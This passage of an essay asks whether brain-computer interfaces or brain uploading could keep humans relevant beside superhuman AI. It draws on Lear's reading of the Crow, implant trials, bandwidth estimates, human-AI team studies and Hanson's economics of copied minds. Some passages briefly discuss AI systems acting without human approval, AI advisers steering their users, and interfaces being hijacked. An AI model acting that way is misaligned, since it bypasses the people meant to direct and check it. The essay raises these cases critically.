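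Plenty Coups had done a great deal in those years, including farming, running a store and travelling to Washington many times to defend Crow land. The philosopher Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), asked how his remark could still be true. Lear's answer starts from what the Crow counted as an event. A warrior won honour by "counting coup", such as by touching an armed enemy with a stick. If he planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle, he declared that he would not retreat beyond it. Once there could be no more battles, a man could still push a stick into the soil, but nothing he did could count as planting a coup-stick. Even cooking a meal had once been part of preparing people to hunt and fight. People still ate, but the acts around which the Crow had organised their lives were no longer possible, and neither was succeeding or failing at them.

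Lear calls this cultural devastation, and it differs from the losses Kymlicka had in mind. Besides having fewer options, the Crow had lost the standards by which they told a good life from a bad one, so they could not use those standards to decide what to do next.

When Plenty Coups was about nine, he had a dream that later guided him. In it, the buffalo vanished into a hole in the ground, and strange spotted animals, which turned out to be cattle, came out in their place. Then a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The chickadee is small and weak, but it listens and learns from others' successes and mistakes. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow should learn from them if they wanted to keep their land. The tribe sided with the United States against the Sioux. Later, Plenty Coups urged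 the young to get a white education so that they would not become anyone's victims.

Lear defines radical hope as the confidence that something good will come even though one lacks the concepts to say what it will be. Plenty Coups could not have known what a good Crow life without buffalo or war would look like, but he could still commit himself to the belief that there would be one and that the Crow would be the people to discover it. In 1921 he took part in the burial of the Unknown Soldier at Arlington and laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the tomb. Lear reads this as a way of burying the old standards with honour.

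Lear rests a large interpretation on one sentence in an old man's story, and he says that he is exploring what Plenty Coups might have meant. Plenty Coups was grieving and may simply not have wanted to talk about those years. Lear also contrasts him with the Sioux leader Sitting Bull, whose attachment to the old life Lear treats as a failure to face reality. That judgment is harsh, since the United States had treated the Sioux far worse than the Crow. The Crow strategy also brought losses. The treaty of 1868 left the tribe about 8 million acres, and today's reservation covers a little over 2 million.

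Still, Lear describes how a people can outlive its way of life, a possibility that neither Wolfe nor Waldron quite allows for. The Crow changed almost everything about how they lived, but they did it as Crow, through their own chiefs and according to their own reading of a dream. They also had land on which to do it. When a Montana senator tried to open the reservation to settlers in the 1910s, Plenty Coups and the younger, school-educated Robert Yellowtail went to Washington to oppose him. In 1920 Congress divided most of the remaining land among the members of the tribe.

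## Brain-computer interfaces and the claim that merging keeps humans relevant

Plenty Coups urged young Crow to avoid becoming victims by learning what white people knew. People who want to merge with AI have a similar aim but doubt that learning will be enough. A Crow student could learn law or accounting at school. But if AI systems outmatch humans at nearly everything and keep improving, education won't close the gap, so advocates of merging propose using brain-computer interfaces to change people's abilities directly.

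### The case for merging

Their argument has three premises:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans at nearly everything.
2. Whoever falls behind loses influence over what happens.
3. A close enough link to AI would carry humans along as it improved.

In the 2017 essay that called merging the best case, Altman wrote that superhuman AI will come unless people destroy themselves first. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, because only one can succeed. Merging would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). This version of the argument requires humans and AI to share interests, but it does not require humans to be good at anything. Altman could therefore count close friendship with a chatbot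 as merging, along with electrodes in the brain.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that people have "a bandwidth problem" because they think much faster than they can type or speak. In his view, a fast enough implant would remove this bottleneck and let people live in symbiosis with AI. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that Musk's reasoning is a standard response to the fear that AI will make humans obsolete, but that the details of how merging would augment people are much less clear.

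The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more interested in growth than in danger. He says the point of being human is "to go to greater frontiers", and he thinks smartphones slow people's access to AI.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, gave a more cautious version in 2024 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that before people could write, they had no way to look back at an earlier thought, so long chains of reasoning must have been very hard to build. Writing changed what humans could think, without surgery. Ball expects each person to direct the equivalent of a ten-person company of AI workers, then a thousand-person one, and thinks people will probably need to augment their brains somewhat to keep up with the output. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, though he doesn't endorse any particular technology, and he allows that a breakthrough in user interface design might be enough. He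 admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace, but thinks they may lose their primacy if they don't try. He hopes people will be able to opt out, but fears that those who merge would outcompete those who refuse.

Writing is a good precedent in one respect, since people who learned to write remained people. It made them more capable and left them indispensable, because a text had no effect until someone read it and acted on it. But an AI agent can both read and act, so the comparison gives little support to the third premise.

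### Three degrees of merging

The loosest form of merging is reliance on AI that stays outside the body. Jones calls this "everyday assimilation" and compares it to how Rome absorbed conquered peoples through roads, language, law and commerce. People have learned to press menu options, and now to phrase prompts to get better answers. They rely on their phones for memory and navigation, and lose some of their skill at both. Jones puts smart glasses and health trackers in a hybrid category because they are worn on the body and change what people notice or do without altering the brain. Unlike Elias Hill, who had to apply for enfranchisement, people don't have to apply for this kind of assimilation or leave anything to take part.

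Relying on a technology may leave a person no more capable than before. Erler and Müller distinguish tools from enhancements, which change how someone's own mind or body works. A calculator does long multiplication for its user, so an employer who needs the answer could keep the calculator and dismiss the user.

A brain-computer interface is a closer form of merging. The brain still does the thinking, but AI may interpret its signals and decide how to act on them.

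In the closest form of merging, an artificial part takes over work that brain tissue used to do. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). A surgeon would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain, and they would grow into it. The system would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals to them with light. These cells would belong partly to the device and partly to the brain, so the boundary between linking to the brain and replacing part of it may blur. The patent covers a design, not an available treatment. Replacing every brain function would amount to uploading, the subject of the next section.

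### How an interface reads and writes

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most high-performance interfaces record spikes with electrodes placed inside the brain, close to the cells. Neuralink fixes its implant in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain tissue below. Electrodes on the scalp don't require surgery but pick up a much blurrier signal.

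Software then has to translate the pulses into intended movements. Suppose one neuron fires about 20 times a second when the user tries to move a hand to the right and about 5 times a second when the user tries to move it left. Its rate also varies for other reasons, so software can get a more reliable estimate by combining many neurons. The user first attempts a series of known movements, and the software learns which firing patterns go with each. It can then estimate the intended movement from the pattern alone and move a cursor.

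A 2026 study used this method for typing. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* reports that researchers assigned each keyboard letter to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). Participants attempted a letter's movement, the system translated their brain activity into letters, and a language model corrected the result. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. One participant, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts* notes that people of the same age without a disability text at about 27 words a minute. The other participant, paralysed from the neck down, managed 47 characters a minute with 81% accuracy.

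The system read attempts to move fingers, which is very different from reading opinions or plans. Other systems can reconstruct some of the meaning of speech that people hear or imagine. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that these systems must distinguish the words a person wants to say from words the person is reading silently, considering or holding back.

An electrode can also send signals into the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. In the part of the brain that handles touch, this can produce a feeling in the hand, and researchers have used this feedback to improve a person's control of a robotic arm. Writing a skill into someone's brain would be far harder. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting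 mistakes, which a pianist adjusts together over years of practice. Stimulation might speed up the practice. Jiang leaves open whether facts or abstract concepts could be written directly.

### What patients have and what companies promise everyone else

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. Several could control a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, compared with the 8 to 10 that people without a disability typically manage with a mouse. Participants who imagined moving their fingers typed at up to 40 words a minute. The company has begun a trial called VOICE, which aims for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation.

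On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with ALS, as Dent reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A pivotal trial is a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. The agency has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

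Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to make brain-computer interfaces for healthy people and thinks implanted electrodes are the wrong approach. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Electrodes go only a few millimetres into the brain, detect only the neurons around them and can scar the tissue. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres deep and can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but it measures neurons' activity less directly. Merge Labs therefore plans to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

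The company has not said how it would deliver the proteins. It would probably use gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first ultrasound device might sit just outside the membrane that covers the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

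Kurzweil joined Subsense, a smaller company with $27 million in funding, as an adviser in September 2026. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan for users to inhale tiny charged particles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company displayed a cap that did not work at the launch event, and it has so far experimented on mice.

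All three companies are starting with medicine, and the two newer ones say they want a consumer product later. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, says that restoring functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum". That may be true of the technology, but the benefits are very different. Typing at 40 words a minute helps a person who cannot move or speak a great deal, while a healthy office worker who already types at 60 would undergo brain surgery and type more slowly with the implant. The cursor results come closest to showing an advantage over healthy hands, but the margin is small.

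### Ten bits a second

Musk's version of the argument can be tested with numbers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this unit to compare how fast people do very different things. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, since a reader can usually guess what comes next. If a word has five letters, the calculation is:

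2 words per second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of study, or just under 12 bits per second for perception alone. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

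The table compares some of Zheng and Meister's figures with those for implants. The figures for implants after 2021 use the same rule of five letters a word and one bit a letter.

| Activity or device | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech at lecture pace | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Speech, average of 17 languages | varies | 39 |
| Reading | varies | 28 to 45 |
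| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| Finger-typing implant, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | about 2 |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 | 40 words a minute | about 3 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 words a minute | about 12 |

The two speech figures differ because the higher one adjusts less for how predictable speech is. Neuralink's cursor score of over 10 does not belong in the table because a cursor test uses targets the user cannot predict, and so counts more bits for each selection.

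Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express if they had a faster way to communicate. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, also largely accepts the numbers, but he argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that rich connections are worth building for other reasons. Someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children, not hear a description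 of them, and someone who has lost the use of their arms may not want a robot to pour beer into their mouth. These are good reasons to restore a lost sense or movement, but they do not suggest that healthy people would think or communicate faster.

A brain-computer link with ten times the capacity of fast typing could carry 100 bits per second. If people can form their choices at only about 10 bits per second, nine-tenths of that capacity would go unused. If the higher estimate for speech is closer to the real limit, people might send 40 bits per second, but they can already do that by talking. Jiang notes that nobody has measured whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain. If one does, the link could run at full speed.

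Even then, the gain would depend on how much of a job consists of sending words. Suppose a lawyer spends five minutes deciding what she wants from an AI agent, types 120 words in one minute, waits an hour and spends ten minutes checking the result. The job takes 76 minutes. A link ten times as fast would cut the typing to six seconds, saving a little over 1% of the total. It would not help her decide what to ask for or judge whether the answer was good. Receiving the answer through an implant would not help much either, because the optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 million bits per second and her difficulty is understanding what she reads. A patient whose implant transmits 1.5 bits per second would gain far more from the same tenfold improvement, because it would take them from slow spelling to the pace of ordinary speech.

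Ball imagines a better use for the link, in which an AI system reads the half-formed connections in a writer's mind, turns them into a request and produces the essay in a few seconds. That would save some of Maya's five minutes of deciding as well as the minute of typing. But a brain holds many things its owner would not endorse, such as words considered and rejected or movements prepared and cancelled. Jiang argues that a decoded signal becomes something a person has said only when they recognise and approve it. Approval happens at human speed, so a system that skipped it could go much faster, but it would be acting on its own guess about what Maya wanted.

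### Chess and the value of a slow partner

A slow partner can still be useful if it notices what a fast one misses, and for a while humans were useful to chess computers in this way. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which humans played with computer help. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters with strong machines, largely because the amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position.

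The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone for about ten years after Deep Blue's win, but that the human now adds nothing. He expects the same pattern elsewhere, with a period when AI beats humans but the two together beat either alone. He thinks merging is so difficult that this period will be over before anyone can do it. In his view, a calculator implanted in the brain is not much better than a handheld one, and a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the person's own. He suggests that rich eccentrics might eventually merge anyway and end up "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

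Chess may be an unusually hard game for humans to stay useful in, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor or a manager may have information that the machine lacks, so experiments on human-AI teams in other kinds of work are better evidence.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as search engines. Users often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

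Ethan Goh and colleagues had tested doctors the year before, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases either with the usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These results fit a wider pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Teams of humans and AI beat humans working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding AI improved performance by nearly half a standard deviation when the human was better, while adding a human reduced it by slightly more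 than half when the AI was better. Teams seemed to do better on creative tasks, such as writing, than on decisions, but few of the experiments covered creative tasks.

An advocate of merging could reply that these teams failed because they communicated badly. A patient who forgot to mention a symptom might do better with a device that could detect it. Bean's results are compatible with this explanation. Goh's are harder to explain that way, because the doctors had the full written cases and could ask GPT-4 anything. They often failed to recognise when its answer was better than their own. A closer link might have raised their scores by making them accept the answer, but then they would have contributed nothing to the diagnosis.

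All these experiments used models that newer ones have far surpassed, and AI now does better than experts at some tasks that depend on judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The expert or model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single AI chip. The study used the best expert attempt at each problem as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

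That efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. If the trend continued, leading models would go from matching the best expert to being sixteen times as efficient in a year. Final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

TasteVal did not test human-AI teams, because the experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. Its problems also had quick, checkable feedback, unlike much of science. In an Anthropic benchmark, models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and models still do worse. But those answers come from researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

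People may remain useful for some time in work where they know something that AI does not, or where success is hard to define. Merging does little to extend that time, because AI is improving quickly while Merge Labs is still many years from a device for healthy users.

The third premise of the argument from the comparison, that merging offers relevance on condition of leaving the group, now looks too simple. Someone with a Neuralink implant keeps the same family, citizenship and species, but gains little relevance in a world of superhuman AI. Replacing large parts of the brain could give a person far more ability, because less of the work would have to pass through slow human tissue, though it would also leave less of the human. So the more relevance people gain by merging, the less human they probably have to become. Canada, by contrast, could have granted Elias Hill full citizenship without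 changing him or his status.

### Keeping control without adding skill

The best reply to the chess argument is that humans could matter even if they contributed no skill, because they could choose the merged system's purposes while the AI supplied the ability. A chess program can find good moves without a human, but it doesn't decide whether chess is worth playing. Similarly, the owner of a shipping company may understand less about ships than any of her captains and still decide where they go. Altman's hope for a single team seems to depend on something like this. Blania also thinks an interface could make powerful AI "meaningful to us".

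Setting a direction takes very little bandwidth. "Stop", "yes" and "the second one" are a few bits each, so the limit of 10 bits per second is no obstacle. But Maya could give the same orders by voice or keyboard, which removes most of the reason for an implant. An implant might still have one advantage, since Jiang lists error signals, emotion and fatigue among the things a better interface could detect. An AI system that detected that its user had noticed a mistake might pause before she could say so.

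Competition would discourage this arrangement. Suppose an AI agent could make a thousand decisions in an hour, and its human partner needed five seconds to approve each one. The approvals alone would take 83 minutes, so the pair would do less than half as much as a rival that didn't need approval. The human could approve an hourly summary instead, but would then be relying on the AI's account of its own decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments that keep humans in charge to lose to those that don't, and a merged system with a working human veto would have the same disadvantage.

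The link could also change the purposes it was supposed to protect. Erler and Müller warn that the maker of an AI adviser might program it to steer users towards the maker's interests, and that outsiders might hijack a brain interface. A device that can stimulate the brain can influence someone more directly than an adviser can. Altman admitted in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms behind his phone pushed him to do, even though they could reach him only through a screen. If an AI system helps form a person's wishes and then carries them out, the person's approval is weak evidence that they are in control.

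Governments could protect human control by reserving important decisions for people, merged or not, and forbidding AI systems to act alone. That might work, but even people who had merged would then owe their influence to the rule and whoever enforced it, so they would still have protected status.

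## Uploading: copying a mind into a computer

People who linked their brains to AI would still do much of their thinking with slow biological neurons. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, would replace those neurons with a copy of the brain running on a computer. An uploaded person could think faster as computers improved, and could copy themselves to do more work. Whether this would keep them relevant depends on when uploading becomes possible and on how much a person's work is worth once workers can be copied.

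### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches the original's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

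Making an emulation takes four steps:

1. **Preserve and image the brain.** Technicians fix it with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. People then correct the software's mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.
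3. **Infer how each part behaves.** Researchers describe every neuron and synapse with equations, and adjust the numbers in them until the model's activity resembles recordings from living brains.
4. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the neurons' signals moment by moment. A real or virtual body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

The third step is necessary because the same wiring can behave in different ways. Suppose a connectome shows that neuron A makes 20 synapses onto neuron B, but not how strong they are, and B fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. If each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, a signal from A raises B's voltage by 6 millivolts and B does not fire. If each adds 0.4, the rise is 8 and B fires.

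Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a count of synapses also omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Most connectomes contain little information about the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond when an animal is hungry or alert. Zanichelli and colleagues call it an open question which of these details a faithful emulation needs.

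Flies are a favourable case because their brains are much alike and their wiring drives most of their behaviour. According to Mineault, learning plays a larger role in the cortex of mammals. An upload is supposed to preserve what one person has learned, so it would depend heavily on the details that a wiring diagram records worst.

### What researchers have mapped and recorded

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. The largest so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, released with the map in September 2026. The table adds the newest fly maps to the figures in *State of Brain Emulation*.

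| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten whole nervous systems | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | Brain and nerve cord of one female and one male | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
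| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | Small samples in patients |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mouse projects are attempting 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Images of a whole mouse brain at the necessary resolution would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes). Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. Compression software has shrunk such files by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes for one human brain.

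The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that to produce a connectome for about a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Checking one mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours or more. Google's PATHFINDER program has cut that labour by a factor of about 80, and many experts expect software to do nearly all of it soon.

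Recording activity is harder, because it requires a living brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The methods that cover the most neurons use proteins that glow when a cell is active but often respond too slowly to show single spikes. Sessions last minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still. Microscopes can't image deep into a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

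Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains that no one can fully record. An upload made this way would have the person's own wiring, but much of its behaviour would come from rules learned from other brains. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people rather than copy any one person.

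Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI. It ran 120 times slower than real time, and they had to guess most of the connections from a coarse MRI scan. In November 2025 GeekWire described a more detailed model of a mouse's cortex. It had nearly 10 million neurons and ran 32 times slower than a real cortex, but it could not rewire itself as a brain does when it learns. Anton Arkhipov, one of its makers, said that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

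### What the virtual flies of 2026 could do

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, a virtual fly follows taste cues to some food, stops to brush dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the parts fitted together. The brain was an existing model of about 140,000 neurons. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, but the engineers used only a few of them. They set by hand how strongly each one influenced separate programs that already imitated real flies' movements. Signals from the eyes had little effect on behaviour, and the fly could not learn. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

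Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk proves little. They connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a separate program to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the trained program, and a randomly wired network would have worked equally well in place of the worm model.

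In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), a team in California, simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord directly from the wiring map, without any training. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, but only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which, so the real wiring seemed to be essential.

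They also tested, outside the body, 15 pathways with known functions, and seven behaved as they do in a real fly. For example, sugar activated a neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed that neuron. One pathway that failed was the escape reflex, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump muscle. In the map, the giant fibre supplies only 0.5% of the input to the neuron that drives this muscle, too little for the signal to pass. In a living fly, an electrical connection carries the signal, but the map does not record electrical connections. The reflex worked once the team added that connection by hand.

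The navigation result did not hold up well. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment a month later, and the fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, with the same large drop when the network was shuffled. But the original design included a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger. With that rule switched off, the fly found 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk. The network contributed only one number, which set whether the fly approached the smell and how strongly. When Muñoz Arias fixed that number at "approach", the fly did about as well with the network intact (23.5 sources), shuffled (22.9) or missing its smell-learning centre (24.8).

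Muñoz Arias also ran the complete nervous systems of both mapped flies in virtual bodies. The virtual flies extended their mouthparts to sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg. Circuits for single legs produced a rhythm, at least in a simplified version of the model, and other neurons gave usable commands for the power and direction of flight. But the flies could not coordinate six legs or stay upright in the air without added controllers. These models have reproduced some of a fly's reflexes and commands, but much less of the coordination that combines them into behaviour.

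Work on mammals this year has mostly aimed at prediction. *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the start-up Exin connected an AI model to a live mouse for three nights. The AI chose sights and sounds, predicted the mouse's brain signals and movements, and revised its model after comparing its predictions with the results. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. Its predictions improved, but it still had trouble with individual responses and unfamiliar stimuli. Exin's digital twin predicts what a mouse will do without copying the causes, so it is a simulation in the sense above. A Stanford project plans a digital twin of the human brain trained on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

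### Wages when anyone can copy the worker

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out what would happen to an economy if uploading succeeded. He calls an emulated person an "em" and applies ordinary supply and demand to workers whom an employer can copy as easily as software.

Suppose a programmer named Ana earns $40 an hour. She uploads, and the computers and power to run her cost $2 an hour. Making another copy costs almost nothing. An employer who pays for a second Ana gains $38 an hour, so employers make more of her. As the number of Anas grows, the wage falls to $20 and then to $10, but copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $2.

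Now suppose Ben also uploads. He costs the same to run as Ana and does 90% as much work in an hour. Once Ana's wage has fallen to $2, an hour of Ben's work is worth $1.80, which is less than it costs to run him, so nobody will pay for a copy of him. In today's economy he would have a good job, because there is only one Ana and she can't work for everybody. When employers can run as many copies of Ana as they want, they have no reason to hire Ben, even though he is only 10% less productive.

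This is why Hanson expects most ems to descend from very few people, perhaps fewer than a thousand, each copied many times to form a large "clan". Ordinary humans could not live on such wages and would retire on investments in an economy that might double every month. On this account, uploading could not serve as a general way for humanity to stay relevant, because it makes a few people enormously important and leaves everyone else, including most of those who upload, with little to offer that others need.

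Other people might own the copies. Gizmodo quotes Hanson's argument that "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence", and in the example an owner would pay the same $2 as an employer. But an owned Ana couldn't refuse a dull task or object when someone deleted her. If that made her work slightly cheaper, owners would outcompete employers, since small cost differences decide who wins in this market.

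### Minds without leisure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where such competition might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), twelve years before Hanson's book. He argued that evolution has no general tendency to produce things people value. Humour, music, dancing and parties may have survived partly because they advertised health and intelligence to mates and allies. Among uploads, an employer could look at a copy's test results instead, so these activities would become a waste of computer time.

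Ana's case shows how strong the pressure would be. If she spends one running hour in ten on leisure, each hour of her work costs $2.22. Ben's work costs the same for each hour of Ana's output he replaces, and he has already lost his place. Unless leisure makes Ana better at her work, a version of her who doesn't want it will take her job.

Bostrom also worried that uploads might gradually stop being conscious. They might replace parts of their minds with standard modules, say for arithmetic or negotiation, that did the job more cheaply than the human version, and anyone who declined would fall behind. If consciousness depended on how the original parts worked together, it could disappear after many replacements, even if each one made sense. The economy might keep growing with nobody in it who could enjoy anything. This scenario requires that minds without consciousness can do the work at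 least as well, and nobody knows whether they can.

Hanson is far less gloomy. He thinks brains are too complex to redesign early on, so ems would be whole human minds with a few adjustments. They would fall in love, gossip and look for meaning in their work, and would be conscious if people are. According to a summary on the website for his book *The Age of Em*, employers would usually copy whole teams together, which suggests that friendships would survive where they helped people work. Ems would be poor, but a pleasant virtual home costs little, and nobody in it would need to be hungry or ill. Hanson adds that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. He assumes most of them found life worth living, and expects ems to feel the same.

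Short-lived copies would make some leisure affordable. Suppose Ana relaxes for four hours each morning and then splits into a thousand copies, each of whom works for four hours. In the evening the employer deletes all but one. That is 4 hours of leisure and 4,000 of work, so the leisure adds only a fifth of a cent to the cost of each working hour. The surviving Ana remembers a life split equally between leisure and work. The other 999 have either died or only lost their memory of an afternoon, depending on what makes someone the same person over time.

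The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who served without complaint, rather than the well-rounded characters Hanson describes. If so, employers could bring about something like Bostrom's outcome without editing any minds, by choosing whom to copy from the billions of people who already exist. Hanson can answer that good work often requires curiosity, humour and getting on with colleagues, and that employers who copied only the most docile people would do badly. That seems right for research or management, but less so for routine tasks.

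Selection also weakens the claim that ems would find their lives worth living. Employers would avoid copying anyone who resented long hours or feared deletion, so the copies that existed would mostly say they were content. They might well be telling the truth, but their contentment would mainly reflect how employers had chosen them, and Ben could learn little from it about whether such a life would be good for him.

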